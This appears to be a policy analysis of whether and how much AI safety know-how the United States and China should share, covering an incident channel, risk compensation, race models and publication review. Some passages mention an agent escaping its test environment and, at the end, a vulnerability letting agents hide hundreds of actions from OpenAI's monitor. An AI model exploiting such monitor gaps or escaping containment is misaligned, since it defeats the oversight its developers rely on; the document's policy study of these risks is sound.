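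After Trump returned to office, his administration mostly avoided the word "safety", and in early 2025 Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing" about it. The talks resumed through economic diplomacy. In September 2026 the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. A few days later Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a separate channel for AI incidents. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke instead of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said Beijing wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

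The announcement left out most of the details the channel needs to work. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents either side should report or what information it should share. Bucknall and colleagues had argued a year earlier that any reporting standard needs to settle these points, including how serious an incident must be to be reported.

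Experts told VOA which AI incidents the two governments might discuss. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and would need technical staff to handle the alerts. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and wanted both leaders to hear quickly about anything that affected nuclear command systems.

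Alerts mostly describe what happened, but they can also include a technique. Suppose an American laboratory warns Beijing that an agent escaped from its test environment. If the warning explains which weakness the agent used and how to fix it, a Chinese laboratory can protect itself the same day. But the explanation also shows how capable the American agent is and where similar test environments may be vulnerable. A warning without these details would reveal less, but the Chinese laboratory might make the same mistake a week later. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

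The dialogue itself may go further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible subjects. The Straits Times reported that the exchange of best practices he expected in November would also cover ways of keeping human judgement in command. The part about testing could mean rules on when to test and who decides, which fall under protocols, the safest of Bucknall's four areas. It could also mean ways to bring out a model's hidden abilities, which fall under evaluations, and in that case the Americans would have to settle the engineer's question for themselves.

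Bessent was speaking about a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. The day before that summit, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By then, neither government had announced giving the other a safety technique, and the exchange of testing practices was still only expected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He thought the United States was ahead in AI, but that China was near enough to believe it could catch up.

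## Whether safer technology leads to riskier behaviour

Even if the United States and China exchange testing practices, accidents may not fall. A company that trusts its models more may give them harder jobs, and an army may deploy a weapon it used to keep in storage. This is called risk compensation, and American officials also feared it when they considered sharing nuclear locks. The best evidence on it comes from road safety, while researchers studying it in AI have mainly used formal models.

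### What drivers did with safer cars

In the 1960s the US government began to require safety features in new cars, such as seat belts, padded dashboards and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier trends. He concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths, partly because better-protected drivers took more risks. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians did, although his comparison between states did not show this pattern.

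Most later researchers found a smaller effect. Robert Crandall and John Graham reported in 1984 that drivers compensated somewhat, but the rules still saved lives overall. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat belt laws across the United States and found that belts saved fewer lives than the government had assumed. They found no significant evidence, however, that people who wore belts drove more carelessly.

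A study of Munich taxis gave Peltzman's idea more support. Some of the taxis had antilock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard. Taxis with these brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them. Observers riding as ordinary passengers noted that drivers with antilock brakes took sharper turns and kept to their lanes less well.

James Hedlund argued in a 2000 review that people compensate more for a safety measure when they notice it, when it affects them, when they have a reason to take more risk, and when they are free to do so. Drivers can feel better brakes every day, for example, but notice a better steering column only in a crash. AI developers often meet all four conditions. They read their own test results, they earn more by giving a model more to do, and few rules prevent them from doing so. This makes them more like the taxi drivers than like people with a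 new steering column. But a company decides through managers, lawyers and engineers, who may be more or less cautious than a driver in a hurry.

### When more use cancels the gain

The number of accidents depends on how often people use a technology as well as on how safe each use is:

accidents = accidents per use × number of uses

Suppose a navy flies 1,000 drone patrols a year and one in 500 ends in a dangerous error, so it has two errors a year. A rival shares a technique that halves the rate to one in 1,000. The navy then has one error a year if it still flies 1,000 patrols, two if it flies 2,000, and three if it flies 3,000. Total errors fall only if the number of patrols less than doubles.

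Increased use can cancel a small safety improvement much more easily than a large one. If a technique cuts the accident rate by a fraction f, the total number of accidents stays the same when use grows by f / (1 − f). An 11% increase in use cancels a 10% cut, but use must grow to ten times its original level to cancel a 90% cut.

The navy might also send its drones to more dangerous places. Suppose the technique halves the number of errors per patrol, but the navy flies 50% more patrols and each error does 50% more damage because the drones now fly near foreign warships. The expected harm is then 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.125 times what it was, so the technique has made things slightly worse even though the number of patrols has not doubled.

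Extra use also has benefits, but the country that shared the technique may not receive them. Better brakes let a driver arrive sooner, which doesn't help the pedestrians who bear the risk. Similarly, a navy may accept three errors in 3,000 patrols because the patrols are useful. The rival that shared the technique gets no benefit from those patrols, and the drones may hit its ships.

The break-even condition doesn't work for a technology that nobody has used yet. A weapon that a government keeps in storage because it is too dangerous causes no accidents in the field, so any improvement that leads the government to deploy it will add some.

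### When a state stops holding back

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, uses game theory to model this last case, with two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and in each period it has some chance of moving up a level. It can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the competition, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

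A disaster is worth −1 to each state, winning is worth 0, and losing is worth −e, where e measures enmity, or how much a state minds its rival's victory. Enmity lies between 0 and 1, so even bitter enemies prefer defeat to disaster. Stafford and colleagues look for equilibria, in which neither state can do better by changing only its own plan. If there are several, they choose the one with the lowest risk of disaster.

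In one example, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. The weaker version causes a disaster 5% of the time, while the powerful version's risk varies. When that risk is above about 20%, both states wait, and they use the weaker version only if the laggard catches up. When it is below about 17%, both immediately use the most powerful version they have.

Their other figures make it possible to calculate the effect of a safety improvement. When the powerful version carries a 22% risk of disaster, both states wait. Each has a 25% chance of advancing in each period, so the laggard catches up before the leader reaches level 3 about 43% of the time. The two then use the weaker version, and about 9% of such races end in disaster. The overall risk is therefore 43% of 9%, or about 4%. If someone shares a technique that cuts the powerful version's risk from 22% to 15%,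 the states no longer wait, and the overall risk rises to about 16%. Even if the technique cut the powerful version's risk to 6%, the overall risk would be about 6%, still higher than the original 4%.

This result depends on the states holding back at first. If they were already using the powerful version, cutting its risk from 15% to 6% would lower the overall risk from 16% to 6%. States with high enmity are more willing to use a dangerous technology, so a safety improvement is more likely to help them. Sharing a modest improvement may therefore do more good between bitter enemies than between mild rivals who are still cautious. However, Stafford and colleagues find that lower enmity never increases the risk of disaster.

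One proposal is that researchers consider waiting to share a safety method until it is good enough to reduce the risk substantially. They could also make a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states have a reason to choose it. A 2022 example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had refrained from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial fix might persuade a government that such weapons were safe enough to use.

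This advice is harder to apply to a chatbot that millions of people already use. Its developer has held back little out of caution, although it may have withheld particular abilities, such as spending money without approval. A better safeguard could reduce accidents in ordinary use and also lead the developer to allow those abilities.

### More developers and closer races

Proliferation can itself cause accidents, as Guest and Williams argued, by adding developers and by making races closer.

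Adding developers raises the risk even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose two developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95², or 9.8%. A shared technique halves each developer's risk to 2.5%, but it also helps three others build systems that carry the same 2.5% risk. With five developers, the chance of at least one accident rises to 1 − 0.975⁵, or 11.9%, even though the original two are each safer than before.

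*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the pressure to hurry. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus s, wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is again enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

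The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e / μ. But if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n for n teams, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

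s = μ / (e × n)

Teams are fully safe if this value is 1 or more. Below 1, doubling the number of teams halves their safety. A larger μ makes teams safer because differences in skill matter more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

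| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still expect mergers between teams to help in most situations.

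The argument that closer races are more dangerous is less reliable. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows every capability, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3, and helping the laggard catch up lowers it further. But Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard can be more dangerous while it is behind. If it fears defeat enough and its weaker technology has a fair chance of working, it may use that technology before it understands the risks. Once it catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely, and the overall risk falls. A laggard with little chance of winning tends to wait, and in that case catching up makes the race more dangerous.

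A technique that helps China catch up could therefore make an accident more or less likely, depending on how willing Chinese developers are to take risks while they are behind. An American who assumes that narrowing the gap always makes an accident more likely may have even the direction of the effect wrong.

Because of these links, accident risk and proliferation risk are not independent, and an assessor can count the same harm twice. In the example with five developers, the 11.9% accident risk already includes accidents by the three newcomers. An assessor who uses that figure should count only other harms under proliferation, such as deliberate attacks or a lost military advantage. The opposite mistake is to leave out the newcomers' accidents altogether by considering only the first two developers, whose combined risk falls from 9.8% to 4.9%.

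### Whether it helps to know a rival's strength

The table suggests that a race becomes more dangerous when a shared technique reveals how capable its owner is. However, the team with the highest score always wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and research usually involves more luck than that.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker state win sometimes. In their model, two states again choose between safety and performance. If their performance levels are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability:

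P(first state wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (k₁ − k₂)))

The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and more than 99% when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one, in which the leader always wins.

Knowing a rival's capability has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners would hardly change the result, while states that learn they are close cut many more corners. When decisiveness is high, the second effect can be stronger, and openness then makes the race more dangerous than secrecy. When decisiveness is lower, cutting corners gains less, and openness is safer. In one set of simulations, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness (m) of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

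Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, and the US Air Force believed that Moscow could have hundreds by 1959. The United States, thinking it was behind, rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles against its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information might have prevented a dangerous race. But the United States kept building after it knew it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The example also concerns how many missiles the two countries built rather than how carefully they handled them.

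The paper uses the space race as its example of a dangerous open race. The Soviet Union publicly launched its first satellite in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. The paper acknowledges that this race was probably less risky overall than many others. The cases show how states might react to news about a rival, but they are too few and too different to test the model.

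The model also covers races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then takes less care, because some of the benefit of its caution goes to its rival. If states don't know their own capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and responsibility for safety is equal, each state chooses a level of safety 45% lower than it would if only the winner's safety mattered, unless it would otherwise have been fully safe. Counting the loser's tests fits AI better than assuming a single final test, because every developer runs many experiments before anyone wins.

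Nobody knows how decisive an AI race would be, which makes it hard to decide whether to share test results. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect governments to treat a race as more decisive when they think progress will be fast and predictable. On that reasoning, disclosure is most useful early and becomes more dangerous as governments come to believe the race is nearly over.

### Sharing to keep a rival out of the race

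The recipient could instead promise to leave the race in return for the technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a bargain. They compare it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

In the model, two states do research on useful, basic AI. Any discovery might also be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives its owner a lasting advantage. Research costs money, and in each period it has some chance of causing a failure that hurts both states. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. It gives the laggard an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the bargain ends and they race.

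The bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race, because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. With a gap of two, both states prefer the bargain. With a gap of three or more, the leader has too little to fear from the laggard and keeps its discoveries to itself. If losing the race is less damaging, the leader in this example won't share at any gap.

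Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing discoveries works. The leader has less reason to keep paying as it moves further ahead, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree to the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

In this bargain, a technique's usefulness is an advantage. The laggard gives up research in exchange for something valuable, so a method like RLHF, which also makes models more useful, would be a stronger incentive than one that only prevents accidents. But the leader has to be able to stop sharing, and it can't withhold a technique it has already published. The bargain therefore requires private, gradual sharing, which is harder to arrange between rivals than publication.

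Stafford and Trager don't model spending on safety, and they assume that technology the leader has already tested carries no risk of failure for the laggard. This leaves out risk compensation and the tacit knowledge a recipient may need to use a technique properly. Chinese engineers could badly apply a method that works in an American laboratory, or trust it with tasks it hasn't been tested on.

The nuclear record gives the idea mixed support. Countries without nuclear weapons, several of which were close to being able to build a bomb, refused to accept a two-tier system without something in return. Stafford and Trager argue that the offer of civilian technology was crucial in persuading them. But they also cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, while joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The help may have worked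 mainly because it came with inspections and a promise not to build weapons, neither of which usually comes with a published AI paper.

Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, consider what the United States should do when a country builds nuclear weapons despite efforts to prevent it. The United States can keep condemning the new arsenal in the hope that the country gives it up, attack before the weapons are ready, or help make them safe. The ban on supplying critical materials makes a country that defies it more likely to end up with an unsafe arsenal.

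In their models, the right choice depends on how strongly the United States opposes any proliferation, on the new nuclear power's size, friendliness and tolerance for risk, and on whether it has yet to build a weapon, has built but not deployed one, has begun deployment, or has fully deployed. For a small enemy such as North Korea, they study a game in which each side tries to influence the other's expectations. North Korea wants to be sure that the United States will never attack, while the United States wants North Korea never to deploy its weapons.

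Timing matters for AI in a similar way. Offering safety help before a country has built a dangerous system may make building one look more attractive, while offering it afterwards can only change how safely the country uses the system. But it is much harder to tell when a developer has built a dangerous AI system than when a country has built a warhead, because a model gains dangerous abilities gradually and its developer may discover them only after release.

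### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each side as a single calculating actor, but AI companies contain safety teams, sales teams and managers who want different things, and a government may not control what its companies release. A safety technique could strengthen the safety team's position in an argument about a release date, or give managers a reason to overrule the team. A model in which the company has a single preference can't represent the difference between these effects.

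The race models also assume that safety reduces performance. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each unit of safety takes one unit off a team's score. RLHF doesn't fit this assumption, because it made chatbots both easier to control and more useful. A developer has no reason to skimp on such a technique. The danger comes instead from what the developer does with the more capable system, which these two models don't cover.

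Other assumptions make the results more optimistic than real life. Stafford and colleagues report the safest equilibrium, which real states may fail to reach. All three race models leave out actors who would prefer a disaster to their rival's victory. However, Stafford and colleagues got similar results about risk compensation when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, and when even the highest level of knowledge was not fully safe.

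The largest gap is that nobody has measured the enmity between American and Chinese developers on a scale from 0 to 1, or the decisiveness of their race. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that decisiveness is difficult to quantify. The figures of 17% and 20% in the example from *Safety Not Guaranteed* come from values chosen to illustrate a pattern, so a laboratory can't use them to judge whether its own technique is good enough to share.

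The quantity in the break-even condition would be easier to measure. A developer knows how many tasks its agents perform and what permissions they have, and could record how both change after it adopts a new safeguard. A rival is unlikely to publish such records, so the country that shares a technique would still have to guess, but it would have a specific question to answer. If the technique halves accidents per use, the question is whether the recipient will more than double its use of agents or move them somewhere an error does more harm.

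## Deciding how much to share without ranking the two risks

A developer who can predict how a recipient will use a safer system still has to decide how much of the technique to explain. Governments, companies and researchers have chosen very different levels of detail.

| Technique | Level of detail shared | Route to proliferation | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear locks, Soviet Union, 1962 | Concept | Weapons at higher readiness | The Soviet Union later had coded locks | Good that the harm was small, weak that the hint helped |
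| Nuclear safety, China, 1990s | Hands-on help with safeguards, nothing on locks | Leaks about warhead design | China built a system for tracking nuclear material | Moderate for civilian sites, weak for weapons |
| Nuclear security, Pakistan, after 2001 | Basic equipment and training, nothing on locks | Leaks about warhead design, higher readiness | Pakistan said it had developed its own locks | Weak |
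| Warhead safety, Russia, 1994–2007 | Joint work, with limits | Leaks about warhead design | Joint technology for monitoring weapons | Moderate |
| RLHF, from 2017 | Full method, published | More useful models | Developers in many countries adopted it | Strong that it spread, weak on how much publication sped this up |
| Induction heads, 2022 | Full findings, published | Ideas for better designs | Two new model designs within a year | Strong for the link, weak for any effect on leading models |
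| WMDP test, 2024 | Full test without the most dangerous questions | Contents of the test | Outsiders found and corrected faults | Good on the corrections, weak on misuse |
| Nuclear classifier, 2025 | Risk indicators, for one company | Contents of the indicators | A working filter for that company | Moderate, mostly from the company |
| Data filtering, 2025 | Code, data and models | Use of the filter to collect dangerous text | Others refined it and found weaknesses | Moderate |
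| Automated alignment research, 2026 | Full method and software | The same procedure can raise capability | Too early to tell | Weak |
| Safety of military AI | Principles | More effective weapons | No known exchange of techniques | Weak |

In almost every case, the owner could separate an idea from the details behind it, and someone reasonably feared releasing one or the other. Nobody could observe what would have happened if the owner had chosen differently, so the evidence is better on how far a technique spread than on whether sharing it did good. The cases differ most in where the danger lies. With modern nuclear locks the danger lies in the details, with induction heads it lay in the idea, and with RLHF it comes from the method's ordinary function. Sharing the idea and withholding the details therefore helps with only some techniques.

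### Scoring each level of detail

Two people can often agree on how much to share without agreeing on which risk matters more. They need two estimates for each level of detail. A is the harm from accidents that sharing at that level would prevent, and P is the harm it would add by spreading dangerous capabilities. Accidents that newcomers to the field cause reduce A and don't count towards P. Each person then chooses a weight, w, for how much a unit of proliferation harm matters compared with a unit of accident harm, and picks the level with the highest score:

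score = A − w × P

All the numbers in this example are invented. The best score in each row is in bold.

| | Nothing | Concept | Full method | Hands-on help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident harm avoided (A) | 0 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Proliferation harm added (P) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Score if w = 0.1 | 0 | 5.9 | 7.6 | **8** |
| Score if w = 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | **6** | 4 |
| Score if w = 1 | 0 | **5** | 4 | −1 |
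| Score if w = 3 | 0 | **3** | −4 | −21 |
| Score if w = 8 | **0** | −2 | −24 | −71 |

Comparing each level of sharing with the next shows where the best choice changes. Sharing the concept instead of nothing prevents 6 units of accident harm and adds 1 unit of proliferation harm, so it is worthwhile if the weight on proliferation harm is below 6. Sharing the full method prevents 2 more units of accident harm but adds 3 more of proliferation harm, so it is worthwhile only if the weight is below 2/3. Hands-on help prevents 1 more unit of accident harm and adds 6 of proliferation harm, so the weight must be below 1/6.

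Sharing only the concept is therefore best for every weight between 2/3 and 6. A safety researcher with a weight of 0.7 and a defence official with a weight of 5 disagree strongly about proliferation, but they would make the same choice. The upper limit is nine times the lower one, so people can agree even if their weights differ by up to a factor of nine. This is possible because sharing the concept prevents most of the accidents, while sharing the details creates most of the danger.

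The weights depend on the units. If an analyst measured proliferation in units half the size, every P would double and every weight would halve, but the range would still be ninefold. Officials don't have to announce a weight, which many would find awkward. They can instead say whether they would accept 3 more units of proliferation harm to prevent 2 more units of accident harm. If everyone would accept the step to the concept and refuse the step to the full method, they agree on how much to share.

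Bucknall and colleagues suggest a stricter test for one kind of technique, a reliable way to stop AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval. They write that a state could share such a technique if doing so lowers global risk and reveals no sensitive commercial or security information. Sharing a technique that passes this test is an easy decision however a state weighs accidents against proliferation, and the scores are meant for the many techniques that do reveal sensitive information.

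### When people still disagree

People disagree when their weights fall on different sides of a threshold, though this may not matter much. A researcher with a weight of 0.5 prefers sharing the full method, and an official with a weight of 1 prefers sharing the concept. But the researcher gives the full method 6 points and the concept 5.5, so they would lose only half a point by accepting the official's choice. The disagreement is harder to resolve if the researcher's weight is 0.1 and the official's is 8. The researcher would then send engineers to help, while the official would share nothing, and each would lose about 2 points by settling on the concept.

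There is less room for compromise when a technique's concept is the dangerous part. Suppose the concept prevents only 2 units of accident harm because nobody can use it without the details, but adds 4 units of proliferation harm because it gives competitors a new idea. The full method prevents 8 units and adds 5, and hands-on help still prevents 9 and adds 10. Sharing the concept alone is now never the best choice. Someone who gives proliferation harm a weight of 1 would publish the full method, and someone who gives it a weight of 2 would publish nothing. Some interpretability findings may be like this, which would explain why people who argue about publishing them so rarely find a middle course.

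People may also disagree about the estimates, which multiplies the effect of any disagreement about the weight. If an official thinks every P is three times as large as the researcher does, the official will choose as if their weight were three times as large. If their weight is also three times the researcher's, the two differences together span the whole ninefold range. The two disagreements may well occur together, because someone who worries about a rival probably also expects it to make good use of whatever it learns.

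Even small errors in the estimates can narrow the range a lot. If the concept prevents 5 units of accident harm instead of 6, and adds 2 units of proliferation harm instead of 1, it is best only for weights between 1.5 and 2.5, which shrinks the range from ninefold to less than twofold. If the concept adds 3 units, it is never the best choice. A group with only rough estimates should repeat the calculation with less favourable ones before claiming that everyone agrees.

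Uncertainty doesn't change the result if people care only about the average outcome. A technique with an 80% chance of adding 0.5 units of harm and a 20% chance of adding 3 gets the same score as one that certainly adds 1. But some people won't accept any increase in the chance of an outcome such as an engineered pandemic, whatever the benefit. No finite weight can represent this view, and people who hold it will only agree to share techniques that carry no such risk.

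### If the rival will find it anyway

People who want to share a technique often say that the rival will discover it anyway, so sharing does little harm. This is true, but it also does less good. Suppose sharing prevents *a* units of accident harm each year and adds *p* units of proliferation harm each year, until the rival would have found the technique after *t* years. Then:

score = a × t − w × p × t = t × (a − w × p)

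If the rival would need one year instead of ten to develop the technique, the benefit and the harm of sharing it both fall by nine-tenths. The score gets smaller, but whether sharing is a good decision doesn't change. If the rival already has the technique, sharing it has no benefit or harm.

The argument is stronger when the rival would learn to make a technique useful and to make it safe at different times. Suppose *a* is 2 and *p* is 1. If both discoveries would take the same time, anyone who gives proliferation harm a weight below 2 would share. If the rival would need one year to find the useful part but five to learn how to use it safely, sharing prevents 10 units of accident harm and adds 1 unit of proliferation harm, so anyone with a weight below 10 would share. If the rival would discover the safe part in one year and the useful part in five, sharing prevents 2 units of accident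 harm and adds 5 of proliferation harm, so only someone with a weight below 0.4 would share.

Commercial developers probably tend to find the useful part of a technique first, because customers pay for it. This somewhat supports sharing methods that are obviously useful but take practice to use safely. That support is weaker when the technique contains an insight that nobody else is looking for.

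Some harms of sharing don't depend on how long the rival would have taken to find the technique. If a technique reveals how advanced its owner's systems are, it does so as soon as the owner shares it. If the rival would have found it the next month anyway, sharing it brings almost no safety benefit to offset that disclosure, so "they will find it anyway" can be a reason not to share. Harm may also be concentrated in a short period. A lead of a few months matters much more at the end of a race than at the beginning, and preventing an accident matters much more just before a dangerous system goes into use.

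### Nobody can take back a publication

A developer can still publish a technique it has withheld, but it can't undo publication, and trying to suppress a published technique may only draw attention to it. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023), a review with recommendations for AI companies, gives this asymmetry as a reason for caution when the effects are very uncertain.

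The asymmetry can sometimes lead people who weigh the two risks differently to agree on what to do. Suppose nobody knows how dangerous the full method in the example is. P is equally likely to be 1.5 or 6.5, which averages 4, and a year of study would show which it is. The benefits and harms build up evenly over ten years. If the only alternative were to publish the concept and stop, a researcher with a weight of 0.5 would publish the full method, because its average score is 6 and the concept's is 5.5. But the researcher can get an average score of about 6.3 by publishing the concept now and the full method a year later if the study finds that P is 1.5.

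For an official with a weight of 1, the same plan scores about 5.7, compared with 5 for the concept alone and 4 for publishing the full method at once. The researcher and the official began with different preferences, but both would now start by sharing the concept.

The plan works because the study is short. If it took five years, the researcher would do slightly better by publishing everything immediately, because too many accidents would happen in the meantime. Some of those accidents could be as irreversible as a publication. Waiting is also pointless if nobody uses the time to study the danger, which can easily happen when a cautious committee postpones a decision and moves on to other work.

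Some forms of sharing can be stopped later, which leaves more room to change course than publishing a paper does. A company can end vetted access to a model on its own computers, and an American scientist giving negative guidance could stop commenting on Russian designs, although the Russians would remember the earlier comments.

Withholding a technique only works if everyone who has it withholds it. If ten developers discover the same dangerous technique, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, there is a 65% chance that at least one will publish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse.

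### Review boards, questionnaires and delayed release

Bostrom also coined the term "information hazards" for the broader category of risks that arise from spreading true information. In a 2020 paper, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Security researchers often favour disclosing software flaws, because a company that knows about a flaw can usually fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers can't assume the same is true in their field, since some harmful uses of AI have no quick fix. *Safeguarding the Safeguards*, a 2023 paper that Oliver Guest co-wrote, considers the earlier decision of which alignment work to support. It advises governments and others acting in the public interest to support work that specifically reduces accident or misuse risks, because some alignment work could make large-scale risks worse.

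Wasil and colleagues looked for procedures in fields that have dealt with dangerous information for longer. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government set up an advisory board for biosecurity. In 2011 the board reviewed a paper on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals, and recommended removing some of the methods. Leading researchers stopped this kind of work for about a year while officials reviewed the rules, and the journal *Science* eventually published the paper. The board's advice wasn't binding, and some scientists have said they would publish despite it.

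In another case, scientists who had found a new form of a lethal nerve toxin reported the discovery but left the toxin's genetic sequence out of their first publication. They gave the sequence to colleagues who were trying to develop an antitoxin.

Wasil and colleagues propose that AI companies set up a review board with at least one member each from the technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would read the abstract of each proposed publication, skim the relevant parts and approve most papers at that point. It would read the remaining papers in full and recommend publishing, not publishing or removing certain details. Wasil and colleagues expected only 3 to 10 decisions to need a full review at the rate companies were then publishing. OpenAI, for example, had listed 18 publications in 2022.

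They also propose that, before a major publication, researchers fill out a questionnaire on harmful uses, effects on competition between developers, and alternatives to full disclosure. Aviation and surgery use checklists partly so that junior team members can raise problems without having to challenge a superior. A questionnaire could help a researcher who is uneasy about a paper in the same way.

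Wasil and colleagues discuss weaknesses in both ideas. A board may slow publication and waste safety researchers' time. A board member who knows the company's leaders are excited about a paper may also fear retaliation for opposing it. Researchers may treat a questionnaire as a formality or use it to justify a decision they have already made. The questionnaire can then make a company feel safer without changing what it publishes.

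The board's position also matters for techniques that reduce accidents. Wasil and colleagues designed these procedures mainly for advances in capability, where they expect secrecy to reduce accidents by giving careful developers a longer lead. They admit that this depends on the leading developers being fairly responsible. If a board used the same reasoning for a safety technique, it could overlook the accidents that the technique would have prevented elsewhere. Requiring the board to estimate both A and P for at least two levels of detail would help, because it would then have to consider the harm of withholding details.

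Another proposal, responsive release, is meant to let researchers delay publishing a finding without losing credit for it. They write up the finding, store it in an encrypted private archive with a reliable timestamp, and explain why they are withholding it. They publish if another team publishes something similar or, if they choose, after a fixed time. Robert Hooke used a similar method in the 17th century when he published his law of springs as an anagram. He could later prove that he had found the law first, without having revealed it to his rivals.

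Withholding a dual-use technique until another team discloses it keeps the owner from being the one who spreads it. But it is a poor way to prevent accidents, because the owner stays silent for as long as others lack the technique. A rival that discovers the technique and keeps it secret would never trigger the release. Wasil and colleagues add that the second team to publish may have to share the credit, and that people may disagree about whether two findings are similar enough.

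Companies would also gradually learn from such an archive how long independent discovery takes, if they recorded when they made each finding and when someone else published it. At present, people who say "they will find it anyway" are mostly guessing.

Wasil and colleagues also draw on the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They think others may accept secrecy about dangerous findings more readily if leading AI companies promise to share what is clearly safe. But a company with commercial secrets to protect may judge very little to be clearly safe.

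### What companies disclose in 2026

It is often hard to tell whether a company withholds information for safety or for profit. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave no details of the model's size, hardware, data or training method, and cited both competition and safety. Google DeepMind reportedly decided in 2025 to delay some papers for competitive reasons. An outside board would have more reason than an internal one to ask which motive applies, but the company would have to trust it with the withheld information.

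In 2026 OpenAI tried a compromise that let outsiders see a lot but publish less of it. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation, and could talk to some of the technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

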